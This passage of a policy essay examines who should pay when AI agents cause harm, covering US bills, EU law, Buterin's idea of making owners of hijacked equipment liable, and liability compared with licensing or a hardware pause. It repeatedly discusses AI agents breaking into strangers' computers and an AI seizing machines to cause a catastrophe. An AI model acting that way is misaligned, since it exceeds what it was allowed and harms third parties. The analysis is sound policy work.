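| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Reckless design or reckless deployment | The claimant or prosecutor proves missing safeguards and what the company knew or should have known |
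| EU AI Act | Companies pay fines to the state, and victims receive nothing | Breach of the duties attached to each role | The regulator proves the breach |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including makers of components, and sometimes importers and sellers | Strict liability for defects | The claimant proves defect, damage and causation, with help from disclosure and presumptions |

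### The AI LEAD Act

The developer section of the AI LEAD Act lets a victim bring a claim against a developer that designed its system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, or broke an express promise about the system. A developer is also strictly liable for selling a system with a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous, even when someone misused it in a foreseeable way.

A victim alleging careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, but the bill waives this expensive step if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific fault if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. This inference resembles Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, and a case where an agent breaks into a stranger's computer is a good candidate for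 the inference.

The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would remove one of the supplier's main difficulties. But a court could conclude that a company such as the supplier cannot sue for itself, because the bill gives the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, and its definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately. This is probably a drafting mistake worth correcting, since the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

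The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others, so both the accounting firm and the software company are deployers. The software company is probably also a developer, because it designed the agent. A deployer is liable in its own right only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The accounting firm did neither when it failed to check the agent's work, so the supplier would have to rely on state negligence law to recover the firm's 20 percent. The bill leaves state law in place except where the two conflict.

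When the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the special rule for deployers can make a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the claims against any deployer that has not modified or misused the system. The rule gives victims someone to sue when a company resells a model from a developer outside the jurisdiction of American courts.

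But the rule is broader than that purpose requires. Since users count as deployers, a small business or a private person could become liable for a defect in a model whose developer is insolvent or unreachable. The deployer may recover what it paid, plus its legal costs, from the developer, but a claim against such a company is rarely worth much. A separate part of the bill would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits. That would make them easier to sue, but they may still have no American assets for the victim to collect.

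The rule for shared fault is harder to interpret because the bill's text and its sponsors' summary differ. Under the text, a developer and deployer that both contributed are "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that each caused. If each owes only its own portion, that is just several liability. The summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes them as jointly and severally liable without that limit. A deployer with half the fault would owe the supplier $5 million under the first reading but could owe $10 million under the second. Congress should settle this before it passes the bill, because it determines whether the victim or a solvent company bears a share that can't be collected.

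The bill is clearer about contracts between companies. A developer could not enforce a term that unreasonably limits its liability to a deployer, so the laboratory's $3 million cap would be open to challenge. This is close to the help small app companies need.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's other bill is narrower and potentially much harsher. Roll Call reports that he plans to make AI firms liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Murphy wants executives to risk prison as well. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they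 knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

These tests differ more than the word "reckless" suggests. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, whereas a company that only "should have known" is negligent. The developer's test is therefore easier to meet. Under it, a court could hold the laboratory liable on the evidence of its own safety testing, although no human intended the break-in. The accounting firm had no idea what its agent would do and would almost certainly escape liability. The software company built and runs the agent, so its position would depend on whether a court treated it as a developer or an operator.

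Negligence is a reasonable standard for damages but a severe one for prison. Criminal law seldom imprisons people for failing to notice a risk, and an engineer can miss a model's dangerous ability without deliberately ignoring it. Reserving criminal penalties for developers that knew of the risk would be safer.

The hacking statute has no rule for dividing damages among defendants, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to create contribution rights under federal statutes that lack them. A software company that paid the supplier in full might therefore be unable to recover the laboratory's share. The sponsors could avoid this by writing a contribution rule into the bill.

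Paul Ohm's proposals to the Senate would divide responsibility by the type of injury. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm suggested that Congress let consumers sue both developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent's cyberattack causes them a loss. He would reserve strict liability for attacks that cause serious physical injury or death. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family would not have to prove carelessness, but a supplier that lost only money could not rely on strict liability.

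Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first. If they lapse, their sponsors, or the sponsors' successors, could reintroduce them.

### Duties and roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives each role its own duties and punishes breaches with fines, but it does not make anyone compensate a victim. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

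In the accounting example, the laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose model. It must document the model and give the companies that build on it enough information about its abilities and limits to meet their own obligations. If the model is one of the most powerful, the laboratory must also evaluate it, reduce its most serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

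The Act's most detailed duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must manage the risks and design the system to record events automatically and allow human oversight. Deployers, the businesses that use the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. An agent that completes accounts is probably not high-risk, so these duties would not apply to the software company or the accounting firm, even though the agent can do $10 million of damage. The National Law Review reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

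Under Article 25, another party becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would no longer be responsible for that system under the Act, but it would still have to give the employer the necessary information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

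The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Few app companies use nearly that much. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. A software company could accidentally remove the training that stopped a model from hacking and still not count as a model provider.

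### What victims must prove under the Product Liability Directive

European victims would seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software that goes on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The software company is the agent's manufacturer, and the laboratory is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, both are jointly and severally liable to the victim, and national law governs contribution between them. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer can be liable too. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it. None of these companies can use a contract to reduce what it owes the victim.

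Under an unusual contribution rule in the Directive, a company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree not to reclaim from that firm any damages it has paid to a victim. The agreement doesn't stop the victim from suing the small firm.

The supplier cannot use any of this, because the Directive compensates only natural persons. Such people can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. If the agent had also wiped the family photographs on the home computer of one of the supplier's employees, she could claim under the Directive, but the supplier would have to rely on national law for its $10 million loss.

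She would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

To get the companies' records, she would first have to present enough facts to make her claim plausible, perhaps a record from her own computer showing the agent's commands. The court could then order the software company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. It would limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the company did not comply, the court would presume that the agent was defective.

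The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. The first of these grounds is how a breach of the AI Act could help a victim win damages. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

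Even without these facts, she may not need full proof. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the company's disclosures, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will then presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

This should matter in AI cases, since a victim need not explain why a model chose a particular action. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* therefore advises companies to improve their documentation, contracts and insurance. A company that never kept logs would still have little to disclose. The rule on excessive difficulty helps, but legislators could address this problem more directly by presuming a defect when a company kept no logs.

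Manufacturers also have defences. They can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. After the break-ins of 2026, a laboratory would struggle to prove this about hacking. The maker of a component is also not liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product, as under the American component-supplier doctrine.

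### Europe's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have helped the supplier. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to make negligence claims easier under national law, and it covered companies as well as individuals. If the supplier showed that the laboratory had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the agent, a court could have presumed a causal link between the breach and the agent's conduct. For a system that was not high-risk, the court would first have had to find that the link was excessively difficult to prove. To rebut the presumption, the laboratory would have had to show that the training fix would have made no difference. It could no longer have won by showing that the fix prevents only a quarter of break-ins.

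The European Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act, according to *AI liability directive*, its history of the proposal. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of it, argued that companies would also gain from merging 27 national liability laws, Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Voss was willing to drop the text if it added nothing of value.

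The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive. In February 2025 it said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among lawmakers and promised to consider another approach, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that MEP Axel Voss warned of a "Wild West", but his own centre-right group and two others rejected the proposal in committee. Negligence claims over AI now depend on each country's tort law, as Baker McKenzie (2026) explains.

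That July, Parliament published a study that found the two directives inadequate even together and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. But in December 2025, Parliament's legal committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court.

The break-ins of 2026 reopened the argument, and in a debate on global AI rules on 22 October, Socialist and Green members asked the Commission to bring liability rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and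 development as well.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that more regulation would be a mistake while European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments for the failure of the original proposal and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover parts of the problem (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The division does not follow party lines exactly. Voss, also on the centre-right, proposed in the debate an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

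Kokalari's first argument is weak because the AI Act doesn't provide compensation for victims. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, made this point to Tech Policy Press shortly before the debate. He added that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation when a system acts autonomously. Kokalari's second argument is stronger, since new rules cost companies money. But complying with 27 different laws is also expensive.

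Van Sparrentak's comparison is also out of date in one respect. From 9 December, a consumer injured by a defective AI product will have much the same claim as the owner of an exploding charger. Businesses, like the supplier, will not have such a claim, and neither will anyone harmed by a model that its developer is still testing. Her call to cover testing addresses the second gap, but a revived directive would need to cover both.

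## Making the owners of hacked systems pay

All these laws and bills would divide a loss among the companies that built, sold or used an AI system. Buterin suggests also holding the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for instance by hacking it, in the process of causing a catastrophe. They would be liable even if they had not built, sold or used the AI.

Making the owners of hacked systems liable is another way to find somebody who can pay when the user is poor or anonymous. An AI needs machines to cause a catastrophe, and many of the most useful ones are in data centres, laboratories and power stations, whose owners tend to have money and are easy to find. Owners can't know in advance whose equipment an AI will use, so they would all have a reason to improve their security, even if no agency ordered them to. Buterin expects "a very broad incentive" to secure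 the world's infrastructure, especially in computing and biology. He gives the idea only a few sentences and doesn't say whether owners who took reasonable care would also have to pay.

Suppose a laboratory owns a machine that makes DNA, and the machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of falling under an AI's control and contributing to $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. Better security would cost $40,000 a year and halve the risk. If the laboratory would lose only $1 million of its own in a takeover, better security reduces its expected loss by $50 a year, so it won't pay for it. If it is liable for the full $1 billion, the reduction is $50,000 a year, which is more than the security costs, so it will pay.

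But a laboratory can be judgment-proof too. Spending the $40,000 would be worthwhile only if it had at least $800 million or so in assets. Owners are probably richer than the average user, but few could pay for a catastrophe, so the proposal would need compulsory insurance to work as Buterin hopes.

How much each owner's precautions help also depends on how many machines the AI needs. If it needs only one, it can look for the worst-protected laboratory, and 900 careful owners may achieve little while 100 others do nothing. If it needs thousands at once, each machine that an owner secures weakens the attack.

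### Hijacked computers and stolen cars

Lawyers and economists have discussed a version of this idea since February 2000, when attackers used hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with requests. Simpson Thacher, a law firm that analysed the legal risk to the computers' owners, reported that the attacks shut down eBay and CNN for nearly two hours.

The economist Hal Varian argued that the law should place liability on whoever can best manage the risk. He gave the example of cash machines, according to a synopsis of *Managing Online Security Risks* (Varian, 2000). American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, so banks had little reason to prevent fraud. Varian thought it pointless to hold ordinary people liable for hijacked computers, because most had no idea how to prevent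 an attack. He preferred to hold network operators liable, and hoped that insurers would then charge less to companies that installed security updates within two weeks.

Under existing American law, the victim of such an attack would have to show that the computer's owner was negligent. *More Is Different* (Heverly, 2022) compares the owner to a driver who leaves the keys in a car that a thief then crashes into somebody. Courts disagree about whether the driver is liable. California courts have looked for special circumstances, and found them when someone left a 26-ton bulldozer unlocked and unattended, but not when someone left a car with its keys in an unattended lot. A DNA synthesis machine is more like the bulldozer than a home computer is, so courts might reach part of Buterin's result without a new law.

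### What a hacked organisation must do now

All 50 American states require organisations to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed. Federal law adds duties for holders of health data, listed companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Kesari 2024, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*). Listed companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

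Under a 2022 law, infrastructure operators will have to report substantial incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The agency missed its September target, and the rule was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

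EU law requires more of organisations before an attack. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they must have appropriate security for personal data, report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. People can claim compensation if a violation of the GDPR harmed them. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a successful hack doesn't by itself prove poor security, but that the organisation must prove its precautions were appropriate. The NIS2 directive imposes security duties mainly on medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy and health. These organisations must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

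The organisation owes most of these duties to regulators and to people whose data it held. If an AI used the organisation's computers to attack a stranger, the stranger would normally have to rely on negligence law. Buterin's proposal would fill that gap when the harm is catastrophic.

### Evidence from data breaches

Breach notification laws offer a partial test of owner liability for AI attacks, which nobody has tried. These laws make poor security more expensive by exposing it to customers, regulators and lawyers. Because states adopted them at different times, researchers can compare states with and without them.

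*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. An earlier draft described two ways this could happen. Firms might improve their security, or people who received a notice might protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports. Only the first would support Buterin, and the data can't separate the two effects.

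*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) gives a more direct measure, using records of the web server software of 213,810 companies. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. After California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, companies based there ran software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of about ten days on average. The effect was largest among bigger firms.

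Studies disagree on whether breach notification laws reduce the number of breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, whereas *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant fall in their number. The second study also found that firms subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with technical expertise and fix weak computer controls. Breaches are hard to count because, as Romanosky and colleagues noted, the laws force firms to reveal breaches they might have hidden, so a real improvement could look like no change. That can't fully explain Greenwood and Vaaler's result, since they also found no fall in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term.

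Kesari compared individual provisions, matching each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of other states.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify a state regulator | about 10% fewer |
| The law also covers encrypted data | about 10% fewer |
| Basic notice to the people affected | 3–5% fewer |
| Victims may sue | 3–5% fewer |
| Firms must announce even low-risk breaches | about 5% more |

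The right to sue is the closest of these to Buterin's proposal, and it had less than half the effect of notifying a regulator. This counts against the hope that defence will spread without a central body. Kesari concludes that market pressure alone is unlikely to prevent breaches, and notes that victims often struggle to prove a loss a court will recognise.

A legal exemption can lead organisations to adopt the precaution it names without making people safer overall. Murciano-Goroff cites research showing that hospitals encrypted more data where the law exempted them from announcing the loss of encrypted files. But identity theft reports were lower in states that removed the exemption.

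Breach lawsuits are now common. More than 3,000 class actions reached American federal courts in 2025, according to Forrester's *Never Too Small, Part 2*. But the settlements are small for large companies. A security firm counted 73 settlements worth a total of $155 million between August 2024 and February 2025, an average of about $2 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breach Lawsuits Total $155M Amid Cybersecurity Failures*.

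Customers may not punish careless firms either. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied Home Depot after hackers stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. It compared 188 stores that had a rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, since angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. It found no sign that the breach reduced sales at the stores near a Lowe's, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out a fall of as much as 15 percent.

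*Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that firms in states with strict laws, and firms at high risk of a breach, increased their investment in security. But *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that firms also responded by holding more cash, which helps them survive a breach but doesn't prevent one.

Together, the studies support a modest version of Buterin's claim. Legal pressure seems to improve security across many organisations at once, but usually by a few percent, and more at large firms than small ones. Liability for a catastrophe would be a much bigger threat than a $2 million settlement, so it might achieve more. But owners may ignore a danger that none of them has experienced.

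### Victims, clinics and laboratories

An obvious objection is that the proposal punishes victims, since an owner whose machines an AI has hijacked has already suffered a crime or something close to one. A negligence standard would answer most of this objection. A company that ignored a security update for a year would be liable, but one hacked through a flaw nobody knew about, like the one OpenAI's agent exploited in July 2026, would not. However, this standard would give owners no reason to seek protection beyond what courts consider reasonable.

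A small clinic can't defend itself against the most advanced AI, and a negligence standard wouldn't require it to. But even a clinic that took care might have to pay lawyers to prove it. Heverly worries that if large companies such as Amazon could sue ordinary people over hijacked devices, many people would go offline. He would therefore impose a duty on owners of large amounts of computing power and generally exempt small owners, unless their machines played a significant part in the damage, which would normally happen only when the target was small too. Small firms barely reacted to California's law, so exempting them might not reduce security much.

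Computing power is a sensible threshold for attacks that work by sheer volume. For AI catastrophes, a threshold based on what the equipment could do would be better, because a small biology laboratory may own a very dangerous machine but little computing power. For clinics, Varian's argument about network operators suggests placing liability on the company that runs the computer systems of hundreds of clinics, because it can secure them all together.

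Even a large owner can't repair faulty software it bought from somebody else. Kesari reports that the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog think data security law fails because it concentrates on the organisations that hackers attack and neglects the companies that write vulnerable software. This is a strong objection to making only the owners pay. It is weaker if owners can recover part of the money from the software's maker, though software contracts usually limit such claims.

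Liability may also make owners secretive. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that infrastructure operators have told Congress that AI threats make it urgent to renew a law on sharing information about cyberattacks. An owner that describes how an AI got in helps others defend themselves, but may also give evidence to people who later sue it. Legislators could reduce this conflict by barring claimants from using promptly filed reports as evidence, while still letting them prove carelessness in other ways.

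Finally, the proposal might make AI laboratories less careful, because whatever the owners of hacked systems pay reduces what the laboratories owe. The danger is greatest if owners are strictly liable, since a laboratory could then count on their contribution. It couldn't do so under a negligence rule, because careful owners would owe nothing. Another solution is to make owners pay only what the user, deployer and developer cannot. This would preserve the laboratory's full incentive to prevent smaller losses and still give owners a reason to prepare for very large ones.

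### The supplier's own carelessness

The supplier in the accounting example is also the owner of a hacked system. Suppose the agent got in because the supplier had never changed a factory password. Changing it would have cost almost nothing and cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 2 percent to 1 percent, reducing the expected harm by $100,000 a year. By Hand's test, the supplier was careless. But the supplier could have reasonably refused to spend $300,000 a year on guards to watch its network day and night, because the expected harm was only $200,000 a year.

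Most American states reduce a careless victim's damages in proportion to its fault. If a jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to the supplier, its claim falls from $10 million to $8 million. If the three companies divide the rest in the same proportions as before, the laboratory's share falls from $3 million to $2.4 million. If the supplier were 60 percent at fault, it could still claim $4 million in California but nothing in Texas, which bars claimants who bear more than half of the responsibility. A few states, including Virginia, generally reject a negligence claim if the victim was careless at all. That rule is too harsh here, because it would let a laboratory escape liability for a serious fault whenever its model broke into a company with a weak password.

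Courts have traditionally been more generous to victims when the wrong was deliberate. If an accountant had ordered the break-in, he usually could not reduce what he owed by arguing that the victim's password was weak.

The supplier could also become a defendant. Suppose the agent used the supplier's server to enter a customer's network and wiped data worth $2 million. The customer would have to convince a court that the supplier owed it a duty to secure the server, which might be easier if the two companies had agreed to connect their systems. If the jury again assigned 20 percent of the fault to the supplier, its share would be $400,000.

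Buterin's rule would not apply to this case, because a $2 million loss is not a catastrophe. Limiting the rule to catastrophes protects owners from many lawsuits, but it also weakens the incentive he wants to create. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and this rule would produce almost none. If careless owners were also liable for serious but ordinary harm, insurers could learn which precautions work and charge less to owners who take them.

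## The argument that liability centralises less than licensing or a pause

Making the owners of hacked systems liable would push thousands of organisations to improve their security without giving an agency power over them. Buterin sees this as typical of liability, which he calls "a naturally d/acc-friendly style of regulation". Courts are also government bodies, and a large judgment can close a company, so the claim only makes sense as a comparison: that liability leaves decisions about who may build and use AI to more people than licensing or a pause would.

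A rule can centralise in at least four ways, and it may do so in some of them but not others. It may require more authorities to give permission before anyone builds or releases a model. It may raise the cost of entering the market. It may require more monitoring of what people do with computers. And it may increase the damage one authority can do if it makes a mistake or is captured, meaning that it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public.

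### Licensing

Supporters of licensing generally don't think it concentrates power, because they believe a few companies already have too much. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this case in a September letter to the Senate that Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also signed. The signers wanted "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and independent auditors to examine the models. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

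In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in a framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage risks and data, and report harmful incidents. The senators anticipated regulatory capture and asked for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. They also suggested that state attorneys general might share enforcement, and wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies.

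Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is milder in one respect, because it would not require developers to pass a test. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) would still have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying, even as open source, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

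Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* nevertheless describes the bill as requiring "approval", and quotes Dean Ball calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill contains no explicit veto, though officials could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material. It also requires the department to develop stricter options, including licensing requirements, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and possible nationalisation, so Ball has some reason to expect a veto later. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), the senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

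The Senate draft of the same month would include a real veto, though companies could challenge it in federal court, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. That would leave fewer authorities to catch a federal mistake. The negotiators had published no text, and Stan reports that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks were at a standstill by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

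Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Lori Trahan also supports, would rely less on a single examiner. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers' safety measures, and would revoke the licence of any assessor that lost its independence from the AI industry or whose methods became obsolete. Several assessors could then try different methods, although all would need the department's approval.

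### Buterin's hardware pause

A pause would restrict everyone, with no separate judgment of each company's models. The idea gained support in September 2026, when leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

Some plans for a slowdown would give outsiders a detailed view of what companies do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power from research on new capabilities to other uses, which in their example cuts that research's share from 66 percent to 20 percent. To make this verifiable, each company would log every task it runs, with the user, the model, the data and the hours of chip time. Dean and Larsen accept that companies could cheat on a basic version of the scheme, but estimate that stronger auditing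 could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for a coordinated slowdown, plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Buterin's design for cutting the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years needs much less information. He thinks a year of emergency work could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

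Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted chip. Each week the chip would check for digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The hardware would run for another week only if all three signatures were valid.

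The three signatures would not refer to any particular device, so the bodies could not keep one company's machines running without keeping everyone else's running too. Inspectors would randomly check that industrial hardware contained the chip, but nobody would have to look at what the hardware was doing. Developers would notice little until a pause began. Buterin expects the weekly connection to be annoying enough that people would resist extending the scheme to their laptops.

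Buterin prefers this arrangement to a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. He would rather limit everyone equally. He also believes that slowing technology is unstable in the long run, because whoever cheats gets ahead. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, is more hopeful and points out that people have given up or restricted asbestos, leaded products and CFCs, even though they were very profitable. These examples are encouraging, but industry could replace most of these products with something else, and a country that kept using them gained no military advantage.

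Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to start a pause and hard to prevent one. Suppose each body has a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, and a 5 percent chance of signing during a real emergency because somebody has captured it. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnecessary pause is about 14 percent a year. The hardware keeps running in an emergency only if all three sign, a chance of 1 in 8,000. If any two signatures were enough, each kind of failure would have a chance of about 0.7 percent. Buterin's version therefore suits someone who thinks continuing in an emergency would be far worse than stopping needlessly.

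### The three approaches compared

| Measure | Liability | Licensing | Hardware pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give permission? | Nobody, though a court can order a company to stop after a complaint | A national authority, before the release of a covered model | Three international bodies, every week |
| Who can afford to enter? | Anyone who can pay to build, but damages and legal costs may follow | Covered developers that can pay for testing and paperwork, and small developers below the threshold | Almost as many as now in normal times, and very few during a pause |
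| What must outsiders monitor? | Records of the system that caused harm, once a lawsuit begins | Covered models, and perhaps their code, data and hardware | Where industrial hardware is and whether it has the chip |
| What can one bad authority do? | Decide a case wrongly and influence later ones | Block or favour particular companies across a country, or approve a dangerous model | Stop most AI computing worldwide, but not favour one company |

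Liability's clearest advantages over licensing or a pause are that developers don't need an authority's permission to proceed and that one bad authority can do less damage. If a judge in Ohio misunderstands how an AI agent works, the parties can appeal and a judge in Oregon can ignore the ruling. A similar mistake by a national licensing authority affects every developer it covers. Liability is partly centralised too, since a single decision by Congress or the Supreme Court can change it for everyone, but these decisions are rare.

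The comparison is closer on market entry. Licence costs are largely fixed, whereas damages grow with the number of customers. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 0.5 percent of revenue for a developer earning $1 billion, but half of revenue for one earning $10 million. In the accounting example, $20,000 of expected harm per customer remained after all three companies had taken their precautions. A strictly liable software company with 10 customers would therefore expect to pay $200,000 a year, and one with 1,000 customers $20 million.

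But general liability applies to small developers, whom licensing proposals usually exempt. Obernolte's bill would require developers to publish a safety framework only if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. A start-up that spent $10 million would be exempt, but a single lawsuit could ruin it. Fear of lawsuits can also favour large firms that keep their models closed, so licensing with a high threshold may leave more room for small developers than liability does.

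### Building without permission

Liability still has the advantage of not requiring permission. An official on a licensing board may come from a company that already holds a licence, or hope to join one. Even an honest official has a reason to refuse too often, because everybody will know who approved a model that later causes harm, while nobody will find out what they missed if the board rejects a model that would have been safe and useful.

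However, removing the need for a regulator's permission can still leave the decision with a few people. When a laboratory releases a model that might cause a catastrophe, its managers accept that risk for everyone who could be harmed. Rozen names only three American companies with the most advanced models: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Supporters of licensing can reasonably argue that it moves power from a few managers to an elected government, whose decisions voters and courts can review.

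This argument is less convincing when the possible harm is larger. A wealthy company can compensate a supplier for a $10 million break-in, so the case for giving others a say beforehand is weaker. But no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed a million people, so liability would leave the choice with the company without making it bear most of the consequences.

Companies may also need somebody's agreement even where the law doesn't require it. A court can order them to stop, as the court in Hamm did with the clinic's chatbot, and an insurer can refuse to cover a product it considers dangerous. But a company refused by one insurer can try another, while a company refused by the only licensing authority has to persuade a court to overrule the decision.

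### Knowledge that no regulator has

Another argument for liability concerns who knows enough to decide on precautions. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that much useful knowledge is about "the particular circumstances of time and place", and that no central planner can collect it. Prices let people act on such knowledge without passing it on. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

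Liability can attach a cost to harm and leave companies to work out how to avoid causing it. In 1984, Shavell named knowledge as one of four factors for choosing between liability and regulation. He expected that the people who carry on an activity would often understand its risks better than an agency does.

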